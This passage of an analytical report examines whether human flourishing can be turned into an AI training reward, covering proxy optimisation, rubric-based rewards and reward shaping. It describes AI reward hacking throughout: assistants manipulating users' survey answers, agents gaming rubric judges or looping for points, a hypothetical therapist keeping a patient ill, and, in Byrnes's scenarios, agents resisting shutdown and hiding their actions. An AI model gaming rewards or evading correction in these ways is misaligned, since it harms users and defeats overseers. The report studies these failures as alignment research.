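The developer also has to decide what to count. A plain average of the twelve answers gives the two financial questions one-sixth of the weight. VanderWeele and colleagues also published averages without those questions. Including them moves Brazil from ninth to fifteenth and Sweden from eighteenth to thirteenth. The researchers warn against treating either list as a ranking and say there is no unique way to divide a life into domains.

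Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an end. *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*, which tested a translation of the index, calls the financial questions "means" rather than "ends" items. VanderWeele treats belonging to a religious community as a path to flourishing, while Gloo's benchmark treats faith as a separate dimension of flourishing. Without the faith score, the benchmark's averaging method would give o3 about 78 instead of 72.

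The developer might be able to set the weight of each domain of flourishing by asking people. The Global Flourishing Study has asked participants how much they value the different domains. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a city's spare money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Housing | Clinics | Parks |
| Ben | Clinics | Parks | Housing |
| Cara | Parks | Housing | Clinics |

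Two of the three prefer housing to clinics, two prefer clinics to parks, and two prefer parks to housing. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the city has no top priority.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow required the rule to work whatever rankings people hold, to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. He showed that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

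Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it does not show that there is no such thing as the public good, as is sometimes claimed. If a 7 out of 10 meant the same thing for everyone, the city could add up the scores, and the theorem would not apply. Better surveys might make scores more comparable, for instance by asking everyone to rate the same descriptions of imaginary lives and adjusting for how generously each person uses the scale.

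Even if people's scores were comparable, someone would still have to decide how to weigh them. One policy might put two residents at 5 and 5, and another might put them at 2 and 9. Someone who wants the highest total will prefer the second policy, while someone who cares most about whoever is worst off will prefer the first, even if they agree on every score. Sen was reluctant to fix a list of capabilities for a related reason, since he thought public discussion should choose and weigh them. A developer who picks a reward makes that choice for everyone the system affects.

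### Raising the score without improving the life

In an ordinary survey, the interviewer gains nothing if a participant says 8 instead of 6. But the assistant in the example is rewarded based on the answer, and it spends months talking to the person who answers. Like the system rewarded for low pain ratings, it could score well without helping anyone. It might encourage users to compare themselves with people who are worse off, or talk them out of ambitions that could disappoint them. It might annoy unhappy users until they leave, so that only contented ones answer the survey.

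Some cases are hard even to classify. Suppose the assistant persuades a lonely man that his life has a purpose, and his answer to that question rises from 3 to 9. If he has found something he cares about, he is probably flourishing more. If the assistant has flattered him into believing a comforting falsehood, many people would say he is not. He gives the same answer in both cases and may be equally sincere, so measuring his beliefs more accurately would not help tell the cases apart.

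The developer could add evidence that doesn't depend on what the man says, such as how well he sleeps or how often he sees friends. This makes the crudest tricks harder, but the assistant could still nag him into meeting people he dislikes, and his record would improve. Capability measures have a similar weakness, because a school can raise enrolment without teaching anyone to read. An auditor who talked to the man and his friends might well notice the nagging, but an audit good enough to trust is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to repeat for millions of attempts.

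### Two views of ill-defined problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that social problems are "wicked", meaning that they resist definition. A planner working on poverty has no stopping rule like checkmate in chess, and stops when the money, time or patience runs out. There is also no final test of a solution, because its consequences continue to spread for years and may eventually outweigh the benefits that people saw at first. Planners can't undo a motorway and try again, and any harm from the experiment falls on the people who live beside it.

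Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was more optimistic in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). His list of what makes a problem well structured begins with a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. This is nearly a description of a verifiable reward, and one of his examples was a proof checker. But he denied that there was a sharp boundary between such problems and the rest. He thought the world hardly ever presents well-structured problems, and that people create them by preparing messy problems for solution.

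Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. At the start, nobody can say exactly what would count as a good design. The architect divides the house into parts, and each part brings requirements to mind. The heating, for instance, must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and an engineer can calculate whether it will. At any moment the architect is working on something fairly definite, although the whole remains ill defined. Simon found the same pattern in the design of a battleship, which involved about fourteen departments.

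Simon gives a better description than Rittel and Webber of how difficult work gets done. Housing offices make progress by calculating medians and repairing boilers. Rittel and Webber also overstate the extent to which social problems lack stopping rules. Smallpox was a social problem as well as a medical one, and the campaign against it ended when there were no more cases to find. They could reply that smallpox was never a wicked problem, but then their claim applies only to problems that lack a final test, and somebody still has to show which problems those are.

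They are right, however, about the test of the whole, and Simon's paper offers no substitute for it. He was explaining how a machine could work on an ill-structured problem, not proving that the result is good. He warned that the architect may neglect how the parts affect one another, and that a late decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing. In the battleship example, officials met to settle such conflicts and chose the compromises that would do the least harm to the ship, which took judgement about what the ship was for. An architect's client can also move in and complain about the noise, but a society has no outside client, and its members disagree about what it is for.

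### What better instruments could change

Better instruments would help most by reducing noise. Short, frequent surveys and larger samples could detect smaller effects and let researchers learn sooner about changes in people's lives, but they can't make those changes happen sooner. If the value of an education shows in what a person does at forty, a better questionnaire at twenty can improve the prediction, but a reward given then would still be based on a prediction that no one could yet check against the outcome.

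Large randomised trials can also deal with much of the attribution problem when a system affects people one at a time, but not when it affects a whole society, because there is no second society to compare it with. Measurement can't settle how much each part of flourishing should count, since people who accept all the same measurements may still want different things. Independent surveys and unannounced audits would make manipulation harder, but some risk remains as long as the system can influence the people or records that produce its score.

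Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form. People can measure important parts of flourishing well enough to learn from them, but no foreseeable method would turn those measures into a check that a training run could apply to every attempt. The measures are more useful outside training. A developer could have an independent organisation survey an assistant's users a year later, keep the results out of the reward, and have people decide what to change. The survey could then be slow, and training would not directly reward the assistant for distorting the answers, though the developer would still face pressure to produce good results.

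## Adding up measured features of a good outcome

A developer who can't measure a good life as a whole might still measure several features of it and reward them together. David Silver and Richard Sutton make the clearest proposal of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, the general method of training by trial and error that includes RLVR. They expect AI agents to learn increasingly from the effects of their own actions, and they sketch how a user's vague goal could become an agent's reward.

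### A fitness coach that learns from a wearable

Suppose a user tells an agent to "improve my fitness". In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network turns this into a number for the agent to maximise, based on her heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. For "help me learn Spanish", the number could be her exam results. Silver and Sutton call these signals "grounded", because they come from the world after the agent acts. Human graders usually judge advice before anyone has tried it, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on such judgements can't discover strategies the graders don't appreciate.

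The user also gives feedback. If she says she is exhausted, the network changes how it combines the signals, perhaps by giving more weight to sleep. The agent therefore learns to maximise the current combination, while the network learns to adjust that combination to make the user more satisfied. The wearable produces data all day and the user only has to comment now and then, so a little human input can guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set each other goals and change those goals when somebody games them. They add that, as with people, nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

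The fitness example avoids two of the difficulties in rewarding a flourishing society. Fitness changes within weeks or months, and only one person has to be happy with the weight given to each measure.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan will still fail once agents become capable enough. Byrnes works on aligning reinforcement learning agents and says that nobody, himself included, has a good way to do this yet. An agent rewarded for the steps a tracker records can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep can drug her. A powerful enough agent could force her to exercise endlessly and prevent her from switching the agent off. Adding her satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure her into expressing satisfaction.

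Byrnes thinks adjusting the combination does not help if every available combination is dangerous to maximise. He imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 measurements, and calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He accepts that, for now, developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again. He expects this to stop working when agents can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what they are doing.

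One commenter on the post suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that the sketch is incomplete, but that developers will be able to improve it before AI systems can do irreparable damage. Another commenter argued that reward hacking would limit the agents' abilities too. On this view, an agent rewarded for scientific papers that merely look good will not become a good scientist, so developers would have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes answered that developers could delay the reward, for example until the money an agent was supposed to earn is in the bank. He thinks this could produce a very profitable agent that would still turn on its owner if it got the chance.

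Most of Byrnes's scenarios need an agent with far more power over the user than a fitness app has. But the coach could still do ordinary harm by encouraging a user with a sore knee to keep walking, because no sensor records the knee's condition. If she complains, the network can give less weight to steps, which works if she connects the pain with the advice before the damage is serious. How well the proposal works therefore depends on what the signals leave out, how hard the agent pursues them, and whether the user notices in time.

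### When a whole is the sum of its parts

Silver and Sutton's network could combine the signals in any way, but the simplest way is to score each one separately and add the scores. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved under what conditions this is legitimate. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned such results into a practical method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) and applied it to problems such as where to build an airport for Mexico City.

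The condition is called mutual preferential independence. Take any group of features and hold all the others fixed. The way a person ranks different combinations within the group must stay the same whatever the fixed levels are. If this is true of every group, and there are at least three features that matter, then consistent preferences without sudden jumps can be written as a sum:

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

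Here x₁ is the level of the first feature, and the function v₁ turns this level into a score. With only two features, an additional condition is necessary.

Suppose the user would rather walk 10,000 steps and sleep seven hours than walk 4,000 steps and sleep eight. After she sprains her ankle, her preference reverses. Her ranking of steps and sleep depends on the state of her ankle, so no sum of separate scores for steps, sleep and ankle can match her ranking both before and after the sprain.

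Meeting the condition still doesn't justify adding the raw measurements with fixed weights. The score for sleep, for example, may rise steeply between four and seven hours and hardly at all after that. A fixed weight for each hour would count the twelfth hour as much as the fifth.

G. E. Moore raised a more general objection to adding up values in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of some wholes, which he called organic unities, differs from the total value of their parts. In his best-known example, Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees has little or no value, and that awareness by itself has little, but that awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable. Adding pleasure, which is usually good, can also make a whole worse. Most people think torture is worse if the torturer enjoys it, but a reward that added up everyone's pleasure would count his enjoyment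 as an improvement.

Anyone who wants to keep the sum can redefine its parts. The reward could count "pleasure in things that deserve it" instead of pleasure, and the torturer's enjoyment would then add nothing. This works for almost any interaction between parts, so Moore's examples don't show that addition is impossible in principle. But the more accurate description is harder to check, as it was with the housing office's eviction target. A questionnaire can measure how much pleasure people feel, but no program can check whether something deserves it.

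A flexible network could learn some of these interactions without anyone writing them down. For example, it can learn to value steps less while the user's ankle heals, but only if it gets information about the ankle from the sensors or the user.

### What happens to a feature that nobody rewards

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a simple model of what happens when a reward leaves something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth explains the model and tries to repair its argument.

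In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. Each feature has a minimum value. Raising any feature uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. The true value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them, and increasing any of those always increases the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser fully maximises the proxy, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its maximum.

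The proof depends on the features drawing on the same budget. They often do, since an hour someone spends walking is an hour when she can't see friends. But some good things make others easier to provide. Clean water saves lives and also saves parents from spending time nursing sick children, and an optimiser gains nothing by undoing a benefit that uses none of its budget. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, because the model assumes that every feature uses some of the budget itself.

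A feature at its floor sounds bad, but whether the world has become worse depends on where it started. Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The true value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so the total is highest with some of both. The best possible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the optimiser pushes *y* down to 0. This still uses 1 of the budget, because 2⁰ = 1, so *x* rises until 2ˣ = 19. Both *x* and the total are then about 4.25.

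The optimiser therefore makes things considerably worse if it starts from (3, 3), where the total is 6, and slightly better if it starts from (2, 2), where the total is 4.

Neth doesn't assume the optimiser follows any particular route. If it uses up the spare budget before cutting beauty, the totals change as follows.

| Start | Total at the start | When the spare budget runs out | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
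| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

In both cases the proxy helps at first and does harm later. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues (2023) found similar curves when they trained AI systems against a simplified reward model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed compactness as a general condition under which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. It requires that, for every level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget (ignoring the floors) has a limit in every direction and includes its own boundary. Roughly, this means that if one feature keeps getting worse, gains in the others can't make up for it indefinitely. They proved that when compactness holds, the optimiser can push the true value arbitrarily low if the floor of some omitted feature is low enough.

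Neth finds this condition too weak, because the lowest possible level of beauty may not be very low. His example satisfies compactness, yet the optimiser improves on (2, 2) because beauty can't fall below 0. The condition is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Converting the total *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 can preserve the ranking of states, but it gives every feasible state a value of at least 0, even those where beauty is minus a million. The set of feasible states with a value of at least 0 is therefore unbounded, and compactness fails. But the optimiser still ends up in the same corner, and the best state is still (3.32, 3.32). A condition that explains the harm should not depend on the choice of scale.

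Neth suggests two conditions in its place. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in the best possible states, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Since the optimiser drives all omitted features to their floors, it will never reach the best state. The condition holds in his example from either starting point, so it doesn't determine whether the optimiser will do better or worse than leaving things alone.

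Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is now above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. The best total with no beauty is 4.25, so the condition holds from (3, 3), where the total is 6, but not from (2, 2), where it is 4. Where Actual Balance holds, complete optimisation of the proxy must eventually do harm.

Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well rounded. This is more convincing for some places than for others. A prosperous town has a lot to lose if its government pursues income alone. In a town where many children die of cholera, a government that pursued only clean water might still leave people better off. Defenders of checkable tasks can fairly point out that many great public health successes began from a state more like (2, 2). As Neth says, the mathematical result also concerns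 the long run, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

### Whether a longer list of features helps

The natural response is to measure more features. How much this helps depends on whether a large amount of one feature can make up for having none of another. The example in Neth's paper has two features. This report adds a third, *z*, and raises the budget to 24.

In the table, the proxy is the sum of the rewarded features. The last two columns show the results when the true value is the sum of all three features and when it is their product.

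| Features in the proxy | Levels at the end | True value if it is the sum | True value if it is the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.46, 0, 0 | 4.46 | 0 |
| Two | 3.52, 3.52, 0 | 7.05 | 0 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 |

If the true value is the sum of the features, each one added to the proxy improves the outcome, and rewarding two of the three gets 78% of the possible value. If the true value is their product, rewarding two is no better than rewarding one, because a single feature at zero makes the whole product zero. Food, water and air are like this, since a person without air dies no matter how much food and water they have.

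An incomplete list of features can lead to disaster even when a person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, and so are separable in Debreu's sense. The product of the three features also satisfies this condition as long as all three are above zero, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum.

A guaranteed minimum for the omitted features helps. If a law or some other limit keeps every feature at 1 or higher, rewarding one feature leads to a product of 4.32, and rewarding two leads to 11.97. Both are far below 27, but rewarding two features is now better than rewarding one. Enforcing a minimum also takes some measurement, though often much less than a reward does. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a town has a park than to measure how much its parks contribute to people's lives.

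### Rubrics as a working example

AI developers already add up features when they train models on tasks without a checkable answer. They use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually guided by a reference answer. During training, another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Ordinary RLVR is the special case with a single criterion.

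One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units. The reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of this question's rubric, with the weights from the experiments, to two invented responses.

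| Criterion | Weight | Short, cautious response | Detailed, dangerous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No, recommends all 780 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | Calculation only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
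| Explains what the test result indicates | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The weights total 5.3. The cautious response scores 3.6, a reward of 0.68. The dangerous one scores 2.9, a reward of 0.55, if the judge is strict, but it also gets 0.68 if the judge accepts the calculation alone for the fourth criterion. A doctor would never regard these responses as equally good, because no amount of careful explanation makes up for a dose five times too high. In a weighted sum, though, points for explanation can offset the points lost on the dose.

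Rubrics nevertheless seem to improve training. Gunjal and colleagues compared them with a simpler method in which the judge gives each response an overall mark from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training with the simple marks gave a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written from one.

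In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the criteria. The researchers remark that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". In another test, removing the importance labels from the criteria did not hurt performance. Much of the benefit seems to come from reminding the judge what to look for, and less from the exact weights.

GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and the final HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from fitting responses to that particular judge's scoring. That is a less likely explanation for the gain on the multiple-choice test.

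### Experiments on gaming a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had a panel of three much more capable models from different companies grade the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

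Every 25 steps, the researchers made a weighted count of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted but the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

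With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit the model earned was undeserved. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers had not used for training, confirmed a real loss of quality. The medical model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

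The researchers sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into types. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the response contained only some, as with the dangerous response above. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

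*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from 2026, describes the general problem by treating the judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's biases, and random noise. Known biases include a preference for long or flattering responses. If training increases the bias term, the reward goes up but the response gets no better.

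A better judge makes such mistakes rarer, but it can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger judge, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete, which many of the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges without a rubric have biases too, so this doesn't prove that the responses were worse overall. But it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which rewarded features improve at the expense of others. The unrewarded features didn't fall to their minimum because training stopped long before optimisation was complete.

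### Changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested changing the proxy as training goes on. In Neth's two-feature example, suppose the optimiser has reached (4, 1). Raising happiness slightly further would use eight times as much budget as raising beauty by the same amount, so a new proxy should shift effort towards beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the optimiser will reach the best state if the proxy always tracks the features where extra budget makes the most and the least difference, and everything else stays constant.

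Neth objects that this requires information people lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. Somebody has to be able to measure every feature, because any of them may have to be included in the proxy at some point. They also have to know how much each feature contributes to the true value, and hold constant features they may be unable to measure. The proof also relies on compactness.

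Several methods change rubrics in less demanding ways. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. This can reduce gaming by making any one criterion harder to exploit, but the criteria still all come from the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. This could include adding a missing criterion if a person or model notices the omission.

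The user feedback that Silver and Sutton describe has an advantage here, because the user can complain about something that was never on the list of measured features. If her knee hurts, she can say so without measuring its condition or knowing how much it should count.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred remedy needs less information. One builds the best proxy available, optimises it until things start to get worse, then looks for a better proxy and repeats. In the table of routes above, someone who started at (3, 3) and stopped at the right moment would reach 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. From (2, 2) she would reach 6 instead of 4.25. The method can make even a crude proxy useful, but it doesn't always work this well, since a bad proxy can do harm from the first step.

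She has to know whether the true value is rising or falling, though not by how much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can help with this in rubric training. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, and calculated how likely it would be to write the same responses without seeing it. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, its responses with and without the rubric become more similar. When this similarity stopped increasing, the panel's score had usually stopped rising too. In all four main runs, the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was no help, because it was still at or near its highest point when training ended.

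This signal shows when a model has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not whether the rubric leaves out something important, because the panel the researchers compared the signal with used the same rubric. To find that out, they had to ask judges who had no rubric.

Neth points out that outside training, delays and unrelated events can hide whether a proxy is doing harm, as they do in surveys of wellbeing. A developer may also be unable to switch off an agent that resists. Stopping therefore works best where harm shows quickly, has an obvious cause and is reversible. Harm from the fitness coach often meets these conditions, because a sore knee usually appears within days and recovers with rest. If an assistant gradually leads its users to neglect their friends, a survey may take a year or more to detect the change, and some of the friendships may be over by then.

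## Rewarding steps on the way to a goal

A reward that adds up features of an outcome still can't be given until the outcome occurs. A developer who can't wait that long can reward the steps that usually lead to it. This method is popular in reinforcement learning because an agent that starts out knowing nothing may hardly ever reach the goal by chance.

If a task takes ten correct steps in a row and an agent gets each step right half the time, only about one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If the training loop compares 16 attempts at a time, as DeepSeek's did, more than 98% of batches contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them. If the developer also rewards the first correct step, about half the attempts receive a reward from the start, and the agent can learn the task step by step.

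Researchers call this reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) points out that it can make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy is best. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess as an example of an end that a designer can write down exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh add "breadcrumbs" for captures, such as 0.1 for a pawn and 0.5 for a queen. Suppose a program can either give checkmate now, as a sensible player would, or take the queen first and try to give checkmate later. Taking the queen earns an extra 0.5, and turning a win into a loss lowers the reward by 2, so the program does better by taking the queen unless this adds more than a 25% risk of losing.

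### Agents that never finished

The queen can be captured only once, but worse failures occur when an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned a reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal.

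OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed a high score would mean a good race. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

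In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward function learned from people's judgements. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. In another game, *Private Eye*, an agent moved left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding, and kept collecting the learned reward without catching him.

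The model rewarded standing on a ladder, though nobody had decided that it should. People judging short clips of the game had presumably preferred those in which the player was making progress, and the model learned to reward that.

### How a small confusion can ruin the outcome

Marklund and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and her vegetables, built a small model in which rewarding an agent for useful steps is harmful, because the agent does worse than if it did the task the way a person would.

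They distinguish the reward of a situation from its value. The reward is what the situation is worth in itself, while the value also counts what will follow if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Standing at the top of the ladder has no reward, but it has a high value because the key is nearby. A proxy conflates the two if it is a mixture of them:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, r is the true reward, and V is the value. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point, so they don't affect which strategy is best.

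Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 at every step and can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible result.

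Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, moving on earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

A proxy reward of 1 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal, even when it could collect a reward of 20 elsewhere. The agent can collect the 20 only about once in 102 steps, which averages about 0.2 per step. By the formulas of Marklund and colleagues, staying therefore earns more whenever the proxy gives the instrumental goal more than about 0.2. With the same numbers, their definition gives this proxy a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and any degree above about 0.06 would lead to the same outcome.

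Their Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that degree, every strategy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step. For a degree of 0.10, the proof requires M to be above 900, although the agent already gets stuck when M is 20.

Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the environment:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
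- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Many human ends can also be reached only once, since a patient recovers from an illness once and a child grows up once.

Rewards learned from human choices are especially prone to conflation, because people think ahead. Someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age. The usual method of learning a reward shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they choose only by what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single move and people think ahead, the method learns V instead of r. In the example above, the instrumental goal would then get a reward of about 18.6 and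 the terminal goal about 19.8, and the agent would again stay at the instrumental goal. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of V and r.

Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a different model. It assumes that people consider both the rewards in a clip and the value of where it ends, and it is meant to learn the two separately. That should help, but the three-state example shows why a small remaining error could still matter.

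### The therapist who never cures anyone

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient who washes his hands compulsively faces whatever triggers the urge and then delays washing, perhaps for only a minute at first. The therapist gradually asks him to wait longer, until he can manage without the ritual.

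Suppose a developer learns an AI therapist's reward from transcripts of human therapists, and the learned reward includes some credit each time a patient holds off for a short period. A cured patient stops using the therapist, so he brings in no more reward. The therapist can get more by having him hold off for a minute every week without ever moving on to longer periods, which would leave him ill.

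They apply the same reasoning to a system that is supposed to shut itself down at the end of its task. If the system earns a reward for each step towards shutting down, it may earn the most by staying on and repeating those steps.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a well-meaning provider would notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it, though the system might then get stuck on another intermediate goal. They also say that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state example, and that a learned reward in a real setting is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The actual failures they describe are from games and simulations. They therefore make a good case that this kind of error can be severe, but give little evidence of how often it is in products people use.

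The first of the two properties also depends on how the task is set up. A contractor who earns a bonus for laying a foundation can't lay the same one again to earn another. One-off rewards prevent endless loops, but they can still change which strategy is best, as in the example of the captured queen.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing the best strategy. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be an estimate of how promising that state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

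F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later.

Klassen explains the idea with a simplified bicycle. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forwards earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forwards and back, so it can keep gaining points forever without reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ = 1, a move forwards earns 2 but a move back loses 4. Going forwards and back then loses 2 points, exactly as it did without any bonus.

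The same is true of any loop. If the agent goes from a to b to c and back to a, its bonuses are

(Φ(b) − Φ(a)) + (Φ(c) − Φ(b)) + (Φ(a) − Φ(c)) = 0

because each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. When γ is below 1, a single loop doesn't cancel exactly. But over the agent's whole future, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the state where it started. Every strategy from that state gets the same adjustment, so the best one is still the best.

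This repairs the three-state example. The faulty proxy gave the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, a bonus of 2 for every step the agent spends there. Suppose the designer instead gives that state a potential of 2 and the others a potential of 0, with γ = 1.

| | True reward | With 2 added at every step there | With a potential of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 | 1 |
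| Each further step there | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Moving on to the terminal goal | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Average per step if the agent stays | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average per step if it always moves on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Arriving earns the same bonus of 2 in both versions. With the potential, though, the agent gets no bonus for staying and loses the 2 when it leaves, so both long-run averages match the true ones. The theorem covers discounted rewards and tasks that eventually end. This example runs forever and uses averages, but the bonuses still cancel around the loop.

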